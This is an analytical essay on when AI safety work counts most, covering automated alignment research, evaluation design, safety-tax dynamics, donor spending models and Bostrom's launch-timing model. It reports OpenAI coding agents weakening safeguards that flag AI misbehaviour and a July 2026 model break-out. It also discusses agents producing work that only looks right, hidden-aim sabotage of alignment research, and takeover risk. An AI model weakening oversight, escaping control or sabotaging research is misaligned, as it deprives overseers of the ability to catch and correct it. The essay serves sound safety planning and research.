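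EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that between March and October, the share of two-to-four-hour tasks that agents completed without help doubled, and the share of four-to-eight-hour tasks rose from 13% to 35%. Some of this improvement may have come from people learning which tasks to give them. Agents remained much better at monitoring training runs than at writing the code that runs finished models.

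People still do most of the directing. High-level planning made up a tiny part of what OpenAI's agents wrote between January and August, and more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention. OpenAI's researchers also complained about the agents' judgement. But the agents' role is growing. In interviews, the researchers said that people came up with the GPT-6 Astra ideas they were asked about, whereas OpenAI's coding agent helped produce key insights for GPT-6.2 Astra a few months later.

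It is harder to say how much of this work improves safety. Contributions to safety and alignment at OpenAI grew by 77% between January and September, the largest absolute increase of any research area the company tracked. OpenAI attributed this to new hires, transfers and the aftermath of the July incident, so the figure doesn't measure how much agents added. Agents can also undo safety work. In October, OpenAI reported that two of its internal coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag bad behaviour by AI.

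Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February, though the estimate relies partly on Claude's own ratings. METR examined Anthropic's progress on clearly defined tasks and found it 1.9 times as fast as the historical rate, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR thought AI assistance probably explained most of the acceleration, but it had no controlled experiment, and Anthropic redacted much of the evidence that METR found most useful. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, warn that models' AI research and development abilities are also getting harder to measure.

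### Choosing what agents work towards

When agents can produce and test ideas this cheaply, the main difficulty is knowing which results to believe. Wen and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck in alignment research is moving from proposing and carrying out ideas to designing evaluations. Chen and colleagues suggest a division of labour in which people choose or build the tests, agents find promising methods, and people refine them.

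This greatly increases the leverage of the person who designs the test. In August, each set of tests guided up to 240 hours of agents' work, and in April a single score guided 800 hours. A new test can now determine what a team of agents does over a weekend, while in an ordinary research group it might influence what a few colleagues try over the following months. Anyone who has the code can also run the search again with a stronger model.

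A simple model shows why a better test is worth more when there are more attempts. Suppose the true quality of methods follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and the test adds a random error with standard deviation *e*. If someone runs *n* attempts and keeps the one with the highest score, its true quality is on average *m*(*n*)/√(1 + *e*²) above that of a typical method, where *m*(*n*) is the expected maximum of *n* draws from a standard bell curve.

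| Attempts | True gain, *e* = 1 | True gain, *e* = 0.5 | Value of the better test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.73 | 0.92 | 0.19 |
| 150 | 1.87 | 2.37 | 0.50 |
| 1,500 | 2.37 | 3.00 | 0.63 |

Halving the test's error helps about 2.6 times as much when agents make 150 attempts as when people make four. With 150 attempts, it helps as much as running ten times as many attempts with the old test. So a researcher who can improve the test would often do better to spend the week on that than on inventing another method.

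In the model, with 150 attempts and *e* = 1, the winning method appears to be 3.7 above average, twice its true advantage. A hidden test whose errors are unrelated to the first test's would reveal the difference. Real tests can mislead more than this because their errors aren't random. If a test rewards something other than safety, agents will find methods that provide it, and more attempts make this more likely. A bad test then directs as much work as a good one, but in the wrong direction. The first section's formula includes this risk as the "chance of pushing the wrong way".

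The choice of problem matters for the same reason. Sycophancy already has several public tests, so another would probably change little. Some failures have no test because they are new or rare, or were too minor in weaker models for anyone to measure. Agents have nothing to work towards on these failures until someone builds a test. Chen and colleagues list this as the first way automated alignment could go wrong.

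Slow tests are another obstacle. Agents could try so many methods in August because each took about half an hour of training. If a failure appears only after a model has worked on its own for two days, one attempt takes as long as 96 of those training runs. Capability research usually gets quicker feedback, so the researchers worry that alignment will improve more slowly even if agents work on both.

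### Problems that nobody can score

Bowkis and colleagues, at the UK's AI Security Institute, think the most important parts of alignment research will be hard to automate this way. They distinguish crisp tasks, whose results experts can verify, from fuzzy ones, such as deciding what an experiment implies. For some fuzzy tasks, human judgement is wrong in systematic ways, so training agents on people's approval teaches them to produce work that looks right. Any remaining mistakes will tend to be those that reviewers miss. This can happen even if the agents have no hidden aims.

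People make such mistakes too, and science has usually corrected them through further experiments. Bowkis and colleagues argue that alignment allows fewer corrections, because a company that wrongly judges a dangerous model to be safe may release it before anyone finds the error. Their argument is conceptual, and they don't measure how often agents make undetected mistakes. A recent example from mathematics, where checking is easier, gives some idea of how much work checking can take. The Rundown AI reports that OpenAI released a batch of results from an internal model on 6 October, withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day because of a sign error, and revised fourteen others.

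The hardest task may be combining many results into one judgement about whether a model is safe. Suppose three tests each have a 10% chance of passing a dangerous model. If their errors are independent, all three will pass it only 0.1% of the time. If half of each test's errors instead come from one shared assumption, which has a 5% chance of being false, all three will pass it about 5% of the time. Agents built on the same model are likely to share assumptions, and they can produce hundreds of studies that all depend on them. A person who notices such an assumption, or finds a different kind of evidence, can improve the final judgement more than another thousand hours of the agents' work.

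## Whether automated research makes earlier work worth more or less

If AI agents will soon do most safety research, people who do it by hand today may be adding very little. The 2025 post *Additive versus Multiplicative model of AI-assisted research* summarizes this view as "most of the relevant AI-safety work will be done at crunch time", meaning the short period when AI rapidly speeds up AI research.

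In 80,000 Hours' *Ajeya Cotra on whether it's crazy that every AI company's safety plan* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who has led grantmaking for technical safety research at the funder Open Philanthropy, says that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all expect AI systems to do more and more of the work of making later systems safe. She thinks the step from automated AI research to vastly superhuman AI might take only about 12 months by default. A year of work by a hundred thousand agents could still far exceed everything people had done before it.

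Early work may also add little because other people would have done it later. *Takeoff speeds have a huge effect on what it means to work*, a 2022 essay, argues that this depends on how suddenly AI becomes powerful. If the change is sudden, people who worried in advance will do most of the alignment research. If it is gradual, many problems will appear first in ordinary products, and companies will work on them anyway. Early researchers should then look for problems that companies will miss. So far the change looks more gradual than sudden, since companies already pay people to fix many kinds of misbehaviour in their products.

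### Adding and multiplying

The argument that human work is marginal assumes an additive model of research, in which people do some of the work, AI does much more, and only the total matters. The 2025 post contrasts this with a multiplicative model, in which people direct and judge the agents' research, and the agents achieve more when those people understand the problem better.

Suppose people do 10 units of safety work before crunch time and agents then do 1,000 more. Doubling the early work raises the total from 1,010 to 1,020, about 1%. If the agents instead multiply the early work by 100, the total is 1,000, and doubling the early work raises it to 2,000.

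How much this changes the outcome depends on how much work the problem needs, which nobody knows. Suppose the amount needed is equally likely to fall anywhere between 1 and 10,000 units on a logarithmic scale. Within that range, each tenfold increase in the work done adds 25 percentage points to the chance that it is enough.

| Case | Total work | Total if early work doubles | Gain in the chance of success |
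|---|---|---|---|
| AI work adds to early work | 1,010 | 1,020 | 0.1 points |
| A tenth of AI work depends on early work | 1,010 | 1,120 | 1.1 points |
| AI work multiplies early work | 1,000 | 2,000 | 7.5 points |
| AI work never arrives | 10 | 20 | 7.5 points |

In the second case, agents do 900 units of work regardless of the early work, and produce the other 100 by multiplying the early work by 10. Even this partial dependence makes early work about ten times as valuable as in the purely additive case.

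The last row matters even to someone who accepts the additive model. Cotra's plan depends on a period in which AI is very useful for safety but not yet uncontrollable. She describes ways this period could fail to occur, such as a jump to superintelligence within weeks, or systems that are excellent at AI research and poor at everything else. If there is a 20% chance of getting no useful AI work, doubling the early work gains 1.6 points on average, about 15 times the additive figure.

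In the multiplicative model, doubling the multiplier does as much good as doubling the early work, so the model does not show that early work has more leverage than late work. That depends on which takes less effort to double. Doubling the early work of a field of about 1,500 people could take thousands of person-years, whereas a company's leaders could double the late work by giving safety 2% of their agents' time instead of 1%. Cotra thinks the most likely reason for the plan to fail is that companies don't make this kind of shift. She suggests that a company with the equivalent of 100,000 brilliant workers might put only 100 of them on safety.

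### What later agents can build on

A specific technique for correcting a known fault mostly adds to the total, and it may add nothing if agents would soon find something better. In Anthropic's August experiment, agents that started from human ideas did no better than agents that chose their own. A technique developed today can still protect people in the meantime, or make the first research agents safe enough to use, but it is unlikely to guide much of the later research.

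Tests and datasets are closer to the multiplicative case, because agents can use them for thousands of attempts. For example, a researcher might build a collection of models with known hidden faults, so that agents can practise finding the faults and a computer can score their answers.

Research directions are harder to classify. *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* (2025) argues that even a theory that is far from complete can be useful, because people can ask later AI systems to continue it. Without such starting points, people would have to rely more on the systems' own judgement about what to study. In the earlier assessment of MIRI's kind of research, completing seven of ten steps might have been worth very little, but those seven may be worth a great deal if agents can do the last three.

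Several readers of that post disagreed. One guessed that short timelines still cut the usefulness of long-term research by a factor of ten, because researchers could spend the same hours on current systems or policy. They also suspected that theorists liked the argument because it justified what they were already doing. A flawed theory could also do harm if agents took it as their starting point, since the multiplicative model amplifies harmful contributions as well as useful ones.

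People's own expertise may multiply too, since someone who knows a subject well can tell sooner when an agent is wrong. But one commenter on the 2025 post about the two models doubted that agents would need expert supervisors for long. The commenter argued that better ways to monitor and check agents would help more, because they would let people use stronger models at the same risk on every problem at once. Another participant replied that nobody can measure the risk well enough to know when it is "the same". The first commenter suggested comparing plans by how much they worry a safety team, which is workable but depends on that team's judgement.

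The same commenter recommended three kinds of work before crunch time: problems people must solve to use AI research safely, problems AI will be slow to help with, such as policy, and theoretical problems that a few years of effort could turn into ones agents can work on. Routine engineering is a good candidate to postpone, because agents will make it easy.

### When the safety tax is highest

The timing of AI's help matters as much as its amount. *Safety tax functions* (Cotton-Barratt, 2024) treats the safety tax as varying with a technology's power. This covers both the hope that alignment can be solved once, after which the tax would be small, and the expectation that the tax will last forever.

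Cotton-Barratt (2024) argues in *AI safety tax dynamics* that the safety tax needed to prevent an existential catastrophe probably peaks when AI is mildly to moderately better than people at research and strategic planning. AI systems at roughly human level would find it hard to build an independent power base. They could not easily run a rival AI laboratory in secret because it would need so much computing power, and a company watching for sabotage would have a good chance of catching any. The break-out by OpenAI's models in July 2026 fell far short of holding power against a determined response.

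Strongly superhuman AI would be more dangerous if it went wrong, but Cotton-Barratt expects that making it safe would take less extra work. By then, somewhat weaker systems would have developed much of the theory of alignment, and people would have had a lot of practice. Researchers might also have found ways to build systems that think safely without constant checking.

In between, systems would be powerful enough to cause a catastrophe before the theory was ready. Automation would also be at its most uneven, since AI might do some kinds of research far better than people and others hardly at all. Capabilities research could easily advance faster, because its results are easier to measure and it may need less philosophical judgement.

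An example shows how much this order matters. Suppose a company needs one unit of safety progress for every four units of capability progress. Before automation, it has to devote 20% of its research labour to safety.

| Speed-up in capabilities research | Speed-up in safety research | Share of labour needed for safety |
|---|---|---|
| 1× | 1× | 20% |
| 10× | 10× | 20% |
| 10× | 2× | 56% |
| 2× | 10× | 5% |

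If capabilities research speeds up tenfold and safety research only twofold, a company that keeps spending 20% on safety can stay safe only by leaving four fifths of its capabilities labour idle. Few companies would do that with competitors close behind. An early decision that helps agents do safety research sooner therefore gains value both from the research itself and from reducing how much capabilities labour a company must leave idle at the most dangerous time.

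Cotton-Barratt is not very confident about where the peak is, and the fall after it is less certain than the rise before it. In a comment on the essay, Will Aldred put only a 30% to 40% chance on superintelligence being philosophically competent by default, even if it was trying to do what its developers wanted. Cotton-Barratt replied that a narrower skill would be enough for building safe successors: reasoning well about factual questions whose answers nobody can test yet. If AI systems lack even that skill, the tax may stay high for much longer.

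Cotton-Barratt recommends doing more political groundwork now, so that companies and countries can agree to accept a high safety tax when necessary, and speeding up the development of AI applications that would help people through the period when that tax is highest. Work on the first human-level systems should also continue, because nobody can do it later.

### Which research speeds up first

In January 2026, a forecaster predicted that most areas of capabilities research would become ten times as fast with AI's help before safety research did. The forecaster scored ten areas of AI research from 1 to 10 on seven factors, such as how clear the feedback is, how routine the work is, and whether progress depends on labour or on computing power. The final scores combine these ratings with ratings from three AI chatbots, which counted for less.

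| Area | Type | Suitability for automation |
|---|---|---|
| Software that turns models into agents | Capabilities | 7.35 |
| Efficiency of training and running models | Capabilities | 7.09 |
| Producing and selecting training data | Capabilities | 6.22 |
| Post-training methods | Capabilities | 6.21 |
| Tests for dangerous capabilities | Safety | 5.93 |
| Controlling models that may be untrustworthy | Safety | 5.78 |
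| Explaining how models work internally | Safety | 5.53 |
| Better pre-training algorithms | Capabilities | 5.37 |
| Supervising work that people can't easily check | Safety | 4.76 |
| Alignment theory | Safety | 4.04 |

The average is 6.45 for capabilities research and 5.21 for safety research. The two factors that affect these averages most work in opposite directions. Capabilities research has much clearer feedback, but safety research depends less on computing power, so extra labour helps it more. The averages would be equal only if the forecaster had given dependence on computing power more than twice as much weight.

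The forecaster spent about a week on this, asked readers to take it lightly, and was unsure about both the scores and the weights. The scores also don't include dates, which matter because a two-year lead for capabilities would be very dangerous, while a two-week lead might hardly matter. The forecaster accepted that a general advance could speed up all ten areas at nearly the same time.

One reader expected slow feedback to become a bigger problem for capabilities research. Once agents can work for a week, directly testing whether a new agent is better also takes a week, while many safety experiments could still use tasks that take minutes or hours. Capabilities researchers could look for quicker tests, and they already have good ones for pre-training and efficiency, which weakens the forecast without reversing it.

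There is little data to settle the matter. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, agree that safety may be harder to speed up because it is harder to measure, especially if systems hide their misbehaviour. They add that nobody knows whether AI helps safety teams as much as other teams, and suggest that companies compare the two through tests and staff surveys. A company that starts only after most research is automated will have no earlier figures to compare with, so someone has to make this easy decision early.

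According to the forecast, about 95% of the gap between the two averages would disappear if feedback in safety research were as clear as in capabilities research. This suggests that early effort would help most if it went into developing good tests, which would improve individual safety methods and also let agents do safety research in bulk sooner.

### What limits late labour

Computing power may be scarce or unavailable just when safety researchers need it most. Cotra told 80,000 Hours that a company far ahead of its rivals might keep its best models to itself, or charge more than outsiders could afford. Some readers of the 2025 post on long-term research expected competition to keep nearly the best models on sale, while others expected companies to use most of their chips for their own research. In the summer of 2026, outsiders were soon able to buy Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 despite the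 government's interventions.

Funders can prepare by buying chips, or shares that rise with the price of computing power. They can also arrange access to models in advance and set up a way to approve very large grants quickly, since their usual process might take longer than the opportunity lasts. Inside companies, Cotra would like the share of AI labour spent on safety to rise on a schedule, so that nobody has to persuade a company to move an enormous amount of labour suddenly, at the worst moment.

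Money and chips help less where Ord's serial depth matters. Cotra gives the example of a theoretical problem that needs several insights in order. Even a hundred agents would have to find them one at a time.

Suppose a theory needs eight such steps. People take two years over each, and agents take two months because experiments and checking require at least that long. In a 12-month window, agents can finish six steps. If people have already done two, the theory is ready in time. If they have done only one, it is two months late. The four years of human work on two steps therefore determine whether the theory is ready in time, even though agents could have done the same steps in four months. If the theory needed only five steps, agents would finish in time without any earlier human work, which would only make the theory ready sooner.

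Manufacturing and government decisions also take a minimum amount of time. Cotra mentions stockpiles of protective equipment against engineered diseases, and a possible agreement between the United States and China to slow AI progress. AI could help design such an agreement, but officials would still have to meet and accept it. Cotra also thinks the idea needs years to become familiar enough for anyone to propose it in an emergency.

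Preparation also becomes more valuable when nobody can score the work, but for a different reason. More agents may only produce more convincing mistakes. Bowkis and colleagues warn that once agents design their own measures, a subtle flaw in one measure could spread to all the research that relies on it. They suggest practising now on questions with known answers. For instance, agents could continue real research projects that finished after the agents' training data ends, or non-experts could supervise work that an expert can then mark.

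The philosopher Joe Carlsmith is more hopeful in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025). He would start with research that people can check by experiment or formal proof, do a huge amount of it with AI, and use the results to help automate the conceptual work. He thinks there is "a real shot" at doing this safely. If he is right, early work on methods for checking research becomes more valuable, and early work on conceptual problems somewhat less so.

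This assumes that the agents are trying to help. An agent with hidden aims could sabotage alignment research, and Cotra argues that it would have similar reasons to weaken defences against cyberattacks or engineered diseases. Each generation of agents would also help judge whether the next one is safe, so a mistake in assessing the first generation could corrupt every later judgement. People will do much of that first assessment, which gives their decisions an influence that later reviewers may not have.

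Checking everything would make sabotage harder, but it would slow the agents down. Ten reviewers who each check six pieces of work an hour can approve 480 in an eight-hour day, whether the agents produce 500 or 50,000. A method that safely halves the checking time would double how much research people can use. Reviewers also need to stay skilled enough to do the job, and Chan and colleagues warn that people may lose their detailed understanding of the systems as they stop doing the research themselves.

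## Calculations of when effort counts most

The invented examples so far changed one or two factors at a time. Anyone setting a budget or choosing a project must weigh several together, because invested money grows, knowledge improves, competition for attention increases, and nobody knows how much time is left. A few researchers have tried to combine these effects in a single calculation. Most of their inputs are guesses, but the calculations show which guesses change the result.

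### A spending plan from 2022

In *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, Cook and Corlouer (2022) asked how fast donors should spend money meant to make artificial general intelligence (AGI) go well. AGI is roughly AI that can do most mental work at least as well as people. They imagined a single funder who controls all of the effective altruism movement's money for this purpose, which they estimated at $4 billion. Each year the funder spends some on research and some on gaining influence over AI developers, and invests the rest.

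The model follows three quantities: money *M*, research *R* and influence *I*. If *x* is a year's spending on research and *y* a year's spending on influence, the main equations, with the model's default values filled in, are:

d*M*/d*t* = *rM* − *x* − *y*

d*R*/d*t* = *x*^0.3 − 0.03*R*

d*I*/d*t* = *c* × *y*^0.2 × *I*^0.3 − 0.25*I*

Money grows at a rate *r* that starts at 20% a year and falls towards 8.5%. Returns to spending diminish steeply. Doubling a year's research budget produces only 23% more research, and doubling the influence budget only 15% more influence. About 3% of research goes out of date each year. Influence loses half its value in less than three years, for example because the developers a funder knows fall behind others. But a funder who already has some influence can gain more easily. For the competition factor *c*, Cook and Corlouer guessed that a dollar bought 60%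 as much influence in 2022 as in 2015 and would eventually buy only 2% as much.

Research and influence together determine how prepared the funder is when AGI arrives:

*S* = [*γR*^*ρ* + (1 − *γ*)*I*^*ρ*]^(1/*ρ*)

Here *γ* is the relative importance of research, and *ρ* describes how easily research and influence can replace each other. The chance of success is an S-shaped function of preparedness:

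*Q* = 1 ÷ (1 + *e*^(−*l*(*S* − *S*₀)))

The first steps of preparation achieve little, later ones achieve a lot, and the last ones achieve little again. The constant *l* sets how steep this curve is, and *S*₀ sets where its middle lies. In the medium-difficulty case, the chance of success would have been 10% if AGI had arrived in 2022.

A computer then searches for the spending plan with the highest chance of success, averaged over all possible arrival dates. Success counts for 2% less with each year of delay, because another disaster might make the work useless first. These are the approximate shares of capital that the best plans spent each year between 2022 and 2030:

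| Difficulty of making AGI safe | AGI as likely as not by 2030 | By 2040 | By 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 25% | 18% | 15% |
| Medium | 30% | 12% | 10% |
| Hard | 35% | 8% | 5% to 6.5% |

Cook and Corlouer tentatively concluded that donors should spend at least 5% of their capital a year, and in some cases up to 35%. They estimated that donors were then spending at most 3%. Compared with always spending 4% a year, the best plan raised the chance of success by 39% in relative terms for a problem of medium difficulty and a 2030 median, but by less than 2% for a hard problem and a 2050 median.

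### Which assumptions move the answer

If the problem is harder, it is better to spend faster when AGI is probably close and more slowly when it is probably far off. The likely reason is the S-shaped curve. Small improvements gain little at its flat lower end, so a funder with plenty of time does better to save until there is enough money to reach the steep part. With little time, saving doesn't help. The best plan also depended on the funder's wealth, with much faster spending at ten times the assumed budget and saving at a tenth of it.

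The exponent on spending matters even more. Suppose a funder has $100 million, investments return 20% a year, and spending *x* million dollars in a year produces *x*^*η* units of research. The table compares Cook and Corlouer's value of 0.3 for *η* with 0.9, at which research grows almost in proportion to the year's spending.

| Plan | Research produced, *η* = 0.3 | Research produced, *η* = 0.9 |
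|---|---|---|
| Spend everything this year | 4.0 | 63 |
| Spend equal amounts over ten years, investing the rest | 24.5 | 147 |
| Invest for ten years, then spend everything in one year | 6.9 | 326 |

When returns diminish steeply, the funder has to start spending soon, because a large sum spent in a single late year achieves little. When they hardly diminish, waiting is clearly better. A funder who could hire thousands of capable AI agents at short notice would be much closer to the second case, so automated research weakens this argument for spending early.

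Influence gets more expensive over time, but influence bought early fades. Leaving interest aside, a dollar spent in 2022 bought 0.6 units of influence on Cook and Corlouer's scale, of which about 0.08 would remain in 2030. If competition had reached its worst level by 2030, a dollar spent then would buy only 0.02 units, a quarter of what remained from the 2022 dollar. If a 2030 dollar still bought more than 0.08 units, waiting would have been better.

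The model also allows for a late warning, a "fire alarm" after which the funder knows exactly when AGI will arrive. If the funder could spend a tenth of the remaining money in the last six months, the chance of success was 36% higher than with no warning. With a year's notice and a fifth of the money, it was 56% higher. The possibility of a warning also made it better to spend more beforehand, perhaps because earlier research and influence make last-minute spending more effective.

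Tristan Cook chose the roughly 40 inputs himself and says he thought about each for at least five minutes, "sometimes no more". In a later test, he drew nearly all of them at random from wide ranges and looked for spending plans that did well on average. The best constant rate was 4% to 6% a year, and the best two-stage plan was about 8% a year until 2030 and 6% afterwards. These rates are more believable than 35%, though they come from few samples. In a simpler 2021 model from *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?*, the recommended rate never exceeded 5% a year, even if AGI was probably close.

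Cook and Corlouer think their model's biggest omission is research by people the funder doesn't pay. Leaving it out is harmless if there is very little of it, but if there is a great deal, the funder's schedule hardly matters. They also assume that spending can't delay AGI, so their model can't measure the value of campaigning for a slowdown.

### What has changed since 2022

Cook and Corlouer based their estimate on $32.3 billion, of which about $17 billion belonged to Sam Bankman-Fried. His cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, collapsed within weeks of when they first published the estimate. They calculate that halving the money for AI safety would cut the discounted chance of success from about 32% to 22%, while ten times the money would raise the chance to 67%.

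By 2026, people expected a change in that second direction. Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?* discusses donors who became rich through OpenAI and Anthropic, and predicts historically large increases in the speed and scale of giving to AI safety. More money makes each existing dollar a smaller share of the total, but it also makes it possible to try projects that would have been far too expensive in 2022.

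Cook and Corlouer assumed that money would be almost useless for research in the final months, because only a few experts inside a laboratory could do anything helpful. In their equations, doubling a funder's last-minute research budget raised its output by less than 4%. Of their assumptions, this one has held up worst. Anthropic's 2026 experiments with automated researchers suggest that money could buy much more than that, at least for problems a computer can score.

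This has revived the case for saving. In July 2026, Forethought's *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?* presented early research by William MacAskill and Tom Davidson. They argue that donors who expect AI to transform the economy should also expect their investments to grow perhaps 10- to 100-fold. They would spend most of the money during the intelligence explosion, when AI systems rapidly improve AI, rather than treat AGI's arrival as a deadline.

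Manifund's August reply, *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion*, reports that MacAskill suggested in a draft that large donors might give away 5% of their current charitable budget by the end of 2029. It proposes 30% to 50% instead. Spread evenly over the remaining time, MacAskill's figure comes to about 1.5% a year and Manifund's to 10% to 18%. Manifund's annual range fits within Cook and Corlouer's recommendations, while MacAskill's annual rate is lower than what donors were spending in 2022.

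Manifund's main argument is that other donors' investments will grow too. In its example, a donor who gives $1 billion this year provides half of all funding. If the donor waits until the money has grown tenfold, everyone else's AI stock will also have grown tenfold, and the donor's $10 billion will be 1% of a $1 trillion total. If impact depends on a donor's share of funding, waiting makes sense only if the same share will do more than 50 times as much good later. Manifund also argues that new organisations need years to grow, that donors learn by giving, and that donors should act while people still have some control over events.

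Manifund helps donors fund projects, and its post suggests giving Manifund $100 million, so it has an interest in the answer. Its example also assumes that the later donors will fund roughly the same things. If they mostly fund routine research, a patient donor might still find neglected work to support. MacAskill makes an exception for gifts that would let people spend much more, and more effectively, later. Manifund thinks this describes a lot of ordinary giving, which makes the disagreement smaller than it looks from the percentages.

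### Comparing worlds with different arrival dates

Forethought's note of January 2026 asks which timeline a person should plan for, and bases its answer on the value of what people could achieve in each. For each of its three dates for fully automated AI research (2027, 2035 and 2045), it separates two kinds of work:

value of reducing takeover risk = reduction in the chance of AI takeover × value of a future without takeover

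value of improving the future = improvement in a future without takeover × chance of avoiding takeover

In an AI takeover, AI systems rather than people hold lasting control. The first product matters because preventing a takeover achieves less if people then ruin the future some other way. Mia and Will, who wrote the note, each estimated the chance of a nearly ideal future once people have avoided takeover. They split this chance into four steps, each conditional on the earlier ones going well.

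| Chance of | Mia: 2027 | Mia: 2035 | Mia: 2045 | Will: 2027 | Will: 2035 | Will: 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding control by fewer than 20 people | 76% | 80% | 75% | 80.1% | 86.5% | 80.1% |
| Avoiding other catastrophes | 97% | 96% | 95% | 98.5% | 97% | 95.5% |
| Giving power to people with good enough values | 57% | 65% | 55% | 16% | 19.5% | 13.7% |
| Avoiding later failures of reflection or bargaining | 50% | 55% | 40% | 34.5% | 41.6% | 40.1% |
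| Value of a future without takeover | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.14 | 0.044 | 0.068 | 0.043 |

For Mia's 2027 world, the product is 0.76 × 0.97 × 0.57 × 0.50 = 0.21. The note gives 0.14 for her 2045 world, though the four factors listed there multiply to about 0.16. With either figure, 2035 has the highest product. Will's numbers are far lower because he thinks good enough values are rare, but the order of the three dates is the same.

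Mia's first factor varies with the date. In the 2027 world, she gives the United States an 85% chance of gaining a decisive lead over all rivals, with a 22% risk that a small group then seizes power. She gives China a 10% chance of such a lead, with a 50% risk. The total risk is 0.85 × 0.22 + 0.10 × 0.50, or about 24%, which leaves a 76% chance of avoiding such a seizure of power. On longer timelines, she expects slower progress and better preparation to make an American coup less likely, but she also expects China to lead more often. These two trends largely cancel, which is why the middle date does best.

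Preventing a takeover is worth 1.29 times as much in the 2035 world as in the 2027 world by Mia's figures (0.27 ÷ 0.21), and 1.54 times as much by Will's. So someone should plan for 2027 only if they could reduce takeover risk by at least 29% more in that world than in the 2035 world, or 54% more by Will's estimate. For example, if a researcher could cut the risk by 1 percentage point in the 2035 world and by 1.5 points in the 2027 world, the 2027 work would be better by Mia's figures and very slightly worse by Will's.

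Forethought thinks experienced researchers and policy staff who can start immediately may well pass this test. If little time remains, few others will be working on the problem, the risk will be higher, and nobody will be able to train replacements. Funders, however, would find it hard to spend tens of billions of dollars well in a year or two. With more time, their money can grow, new organisations can learn to use it, and they may be able to pay for AI labour for longer. Forethought therefore suggests that people working directly on takeover risk give more weight to the shorter end of a range from 2 to 10 years, and funders to the longer end.

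The note favours timelines of more than 10 years for work on improving a future without takeover, such as preventing coups. People are more likely to avoid takeover in those worlds, so the improvement is more likely to matter. It is unclear whether they could also make a larger improvement, because they would understand the problem better but probably have less influence over the leading AI projects, especially if those were in China or run by a government.

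The note calls several of its numbers "illegible guesses". It reports an initial expectation that longer timelines would lead to better futures, which changed during the exercise. It adds that a slightly different model, or the same exercise on another day, could easily have put 2027 first. Its intended lesson is the need to count the value of the future as well as the reduction in risk, which holds even if all 24 percentages in the table are wrong.

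The note compares worlds with different arrival dates, not different moments in one world. A funder who finds that money has most leverage in the 2035 world therefore still doesn't know whether to spend it in 2027, 2030 or 2034. Some work that matters in the later worlds, such as building a field of safety research in China, would have to begin many years beforehand.

The estimates also leave out how likely each world is. If a researcher would have 1.5 times as much leverage in the 2027 world as in the 2035 world, but the 2027 world is only a third as likely, plans that help only in the 2027 world are worth half as much as plans that help only in the 2035 world.

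### A pause after the system exists

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) examines when people should launch superintelligence (AI far more capable than humans) and whether they should pause first. He considers only the interests of people now alive. He assumes that they have 40 years left on average, and that a successful launch would cure ageing and give them 1,400. On these assumptions, even an immediate launch gives them more expected years of life than never launching, unless the chance that it kills everyone is above about 97%.

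Waiting makes the launch safer, but people die in the meantime. In the basic version of the model, the best delay is:

*t* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*₀(*m*₀ + *r*) ÷ (*m*₀ − *m*₁)]

Here *p*₀ is the chance of catastrophe today and *r* is the continuous rate at which safety work reduces it. The yearly death rates before and after a successful launch are *m*₀ = 1/40 and *m*₁ = 1/1,400. If today's risk is 20% and falls by a tenth each year, the best delay is about eight months. If it starts at 50%, the best delay is just over nine years. The best delay is longest when safety work reduces risk at a moderate rate, because waiting is pointless if the work achieves almost nothing and a short wait is enough if it works extremely fast.

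Bostrom then drops the assumption of steady progress. Before a very capable system exists, researchers have to study weaker ones and guess which methods will carry over. Once it exists, they can test it directly, restrict it, watch how it fails and use it to help with the work. He calls the resulting burst of progress a "safety windfall", which fades as researchers finish the easiest tasks. The table uses the rates from one of his scenarios and assumes a 20% risk at the moment the system becomes ready.

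| Time after the system is ready | Yearly fall in risk | Risk at the end | Average fall per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 3.6 months | 70% | 13.9% | 1.7 points |
| Next 12 months | 25% | 10.5% | 0.3 points |
| Next 5 years | 5% | 8.1% | 0.04 points |

In Bostrom's scenario, risk falls by 5% a year before the system exists. At that rate, a month of work would lower a 20% risk by less than 0.1 percentage points. A month of work at the start of the pause therefore reduces risk about 20 times as much as a month before the system exists. But Bostrom chose these rates as illustrations rather than measuring them, so the table shows what a windfall would imply and isn't evidence that one will happen.

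Suppose the system is five years away and risk falls by 5% a year until then. The best pause is about nine months if the risk of launching today would be 20%, 16 months if it would be 50%, and five years if it would be 95%. These results assume that people care somewhat less about the distant future, that life after a successful launch is twice as good, and that each extra year matters less to someone who already expects a long life.

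Bostrom thinks a company with a clear lead could pause with fewer side effects than a government ban, because the pause would end automatically when a rival caught up. He adds that any lead is now only a few months. In the table, a three-month pause would cut the risk from 20% to 14.8%, which is most of the gain from the fastest phase. Even a small lead could therefore reduce the risk considerably if a company saved it for the right moment. These calculations assume the company would recognize that moment, but capability may rise gradually, with no obvious point at which "the system" exists.

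Pausing earlier could reduce the chance of a useful pause later. Bostrom's list of ways a pause could go wrong begins with the pause coming too early, seeming pointless, and making people less willing to try again. Others include pushing research into secret programmes, provoking competition between states, and letting better chips accumulate so that progress is explosive once the pause ends. Early preparation still matters, because a company can't use a nine-month pause well if it has no tests ready, and it may not get one at all if nobody has worked out how rivals could agree to it.

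In one version of the model, people don't know how dangerous the system is, but its test results give them some idea. The best plan is then to set a rule in advance for responding to the results, instead of a fixed launch date. In the scenario above, testing lengthens the average wait from 1.3 years to 3.2 and cuts the average risk at launch from 20.2% to 17.3%. In another scenario, good results let people launch about two years sooner, at slightly higher risk. Bostrom stresses that tests help only if the people in charge are willing to act on the results.

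### What a focus on people now alive leaves out

Bostrom's model leads to conclusions many people would reject. In the basic version, with risk falling by a tenth each year, the best time to launch is when the chance of killing everyone is still almost 19%. If people can also speed up development before the system exists, doing so is often optimal in the model. In the scenario with five years to go and a 20% risk today, the optimal plan is to skip those five years, pause for 1.3 years, and launch 3.7 years ahead of schedule.

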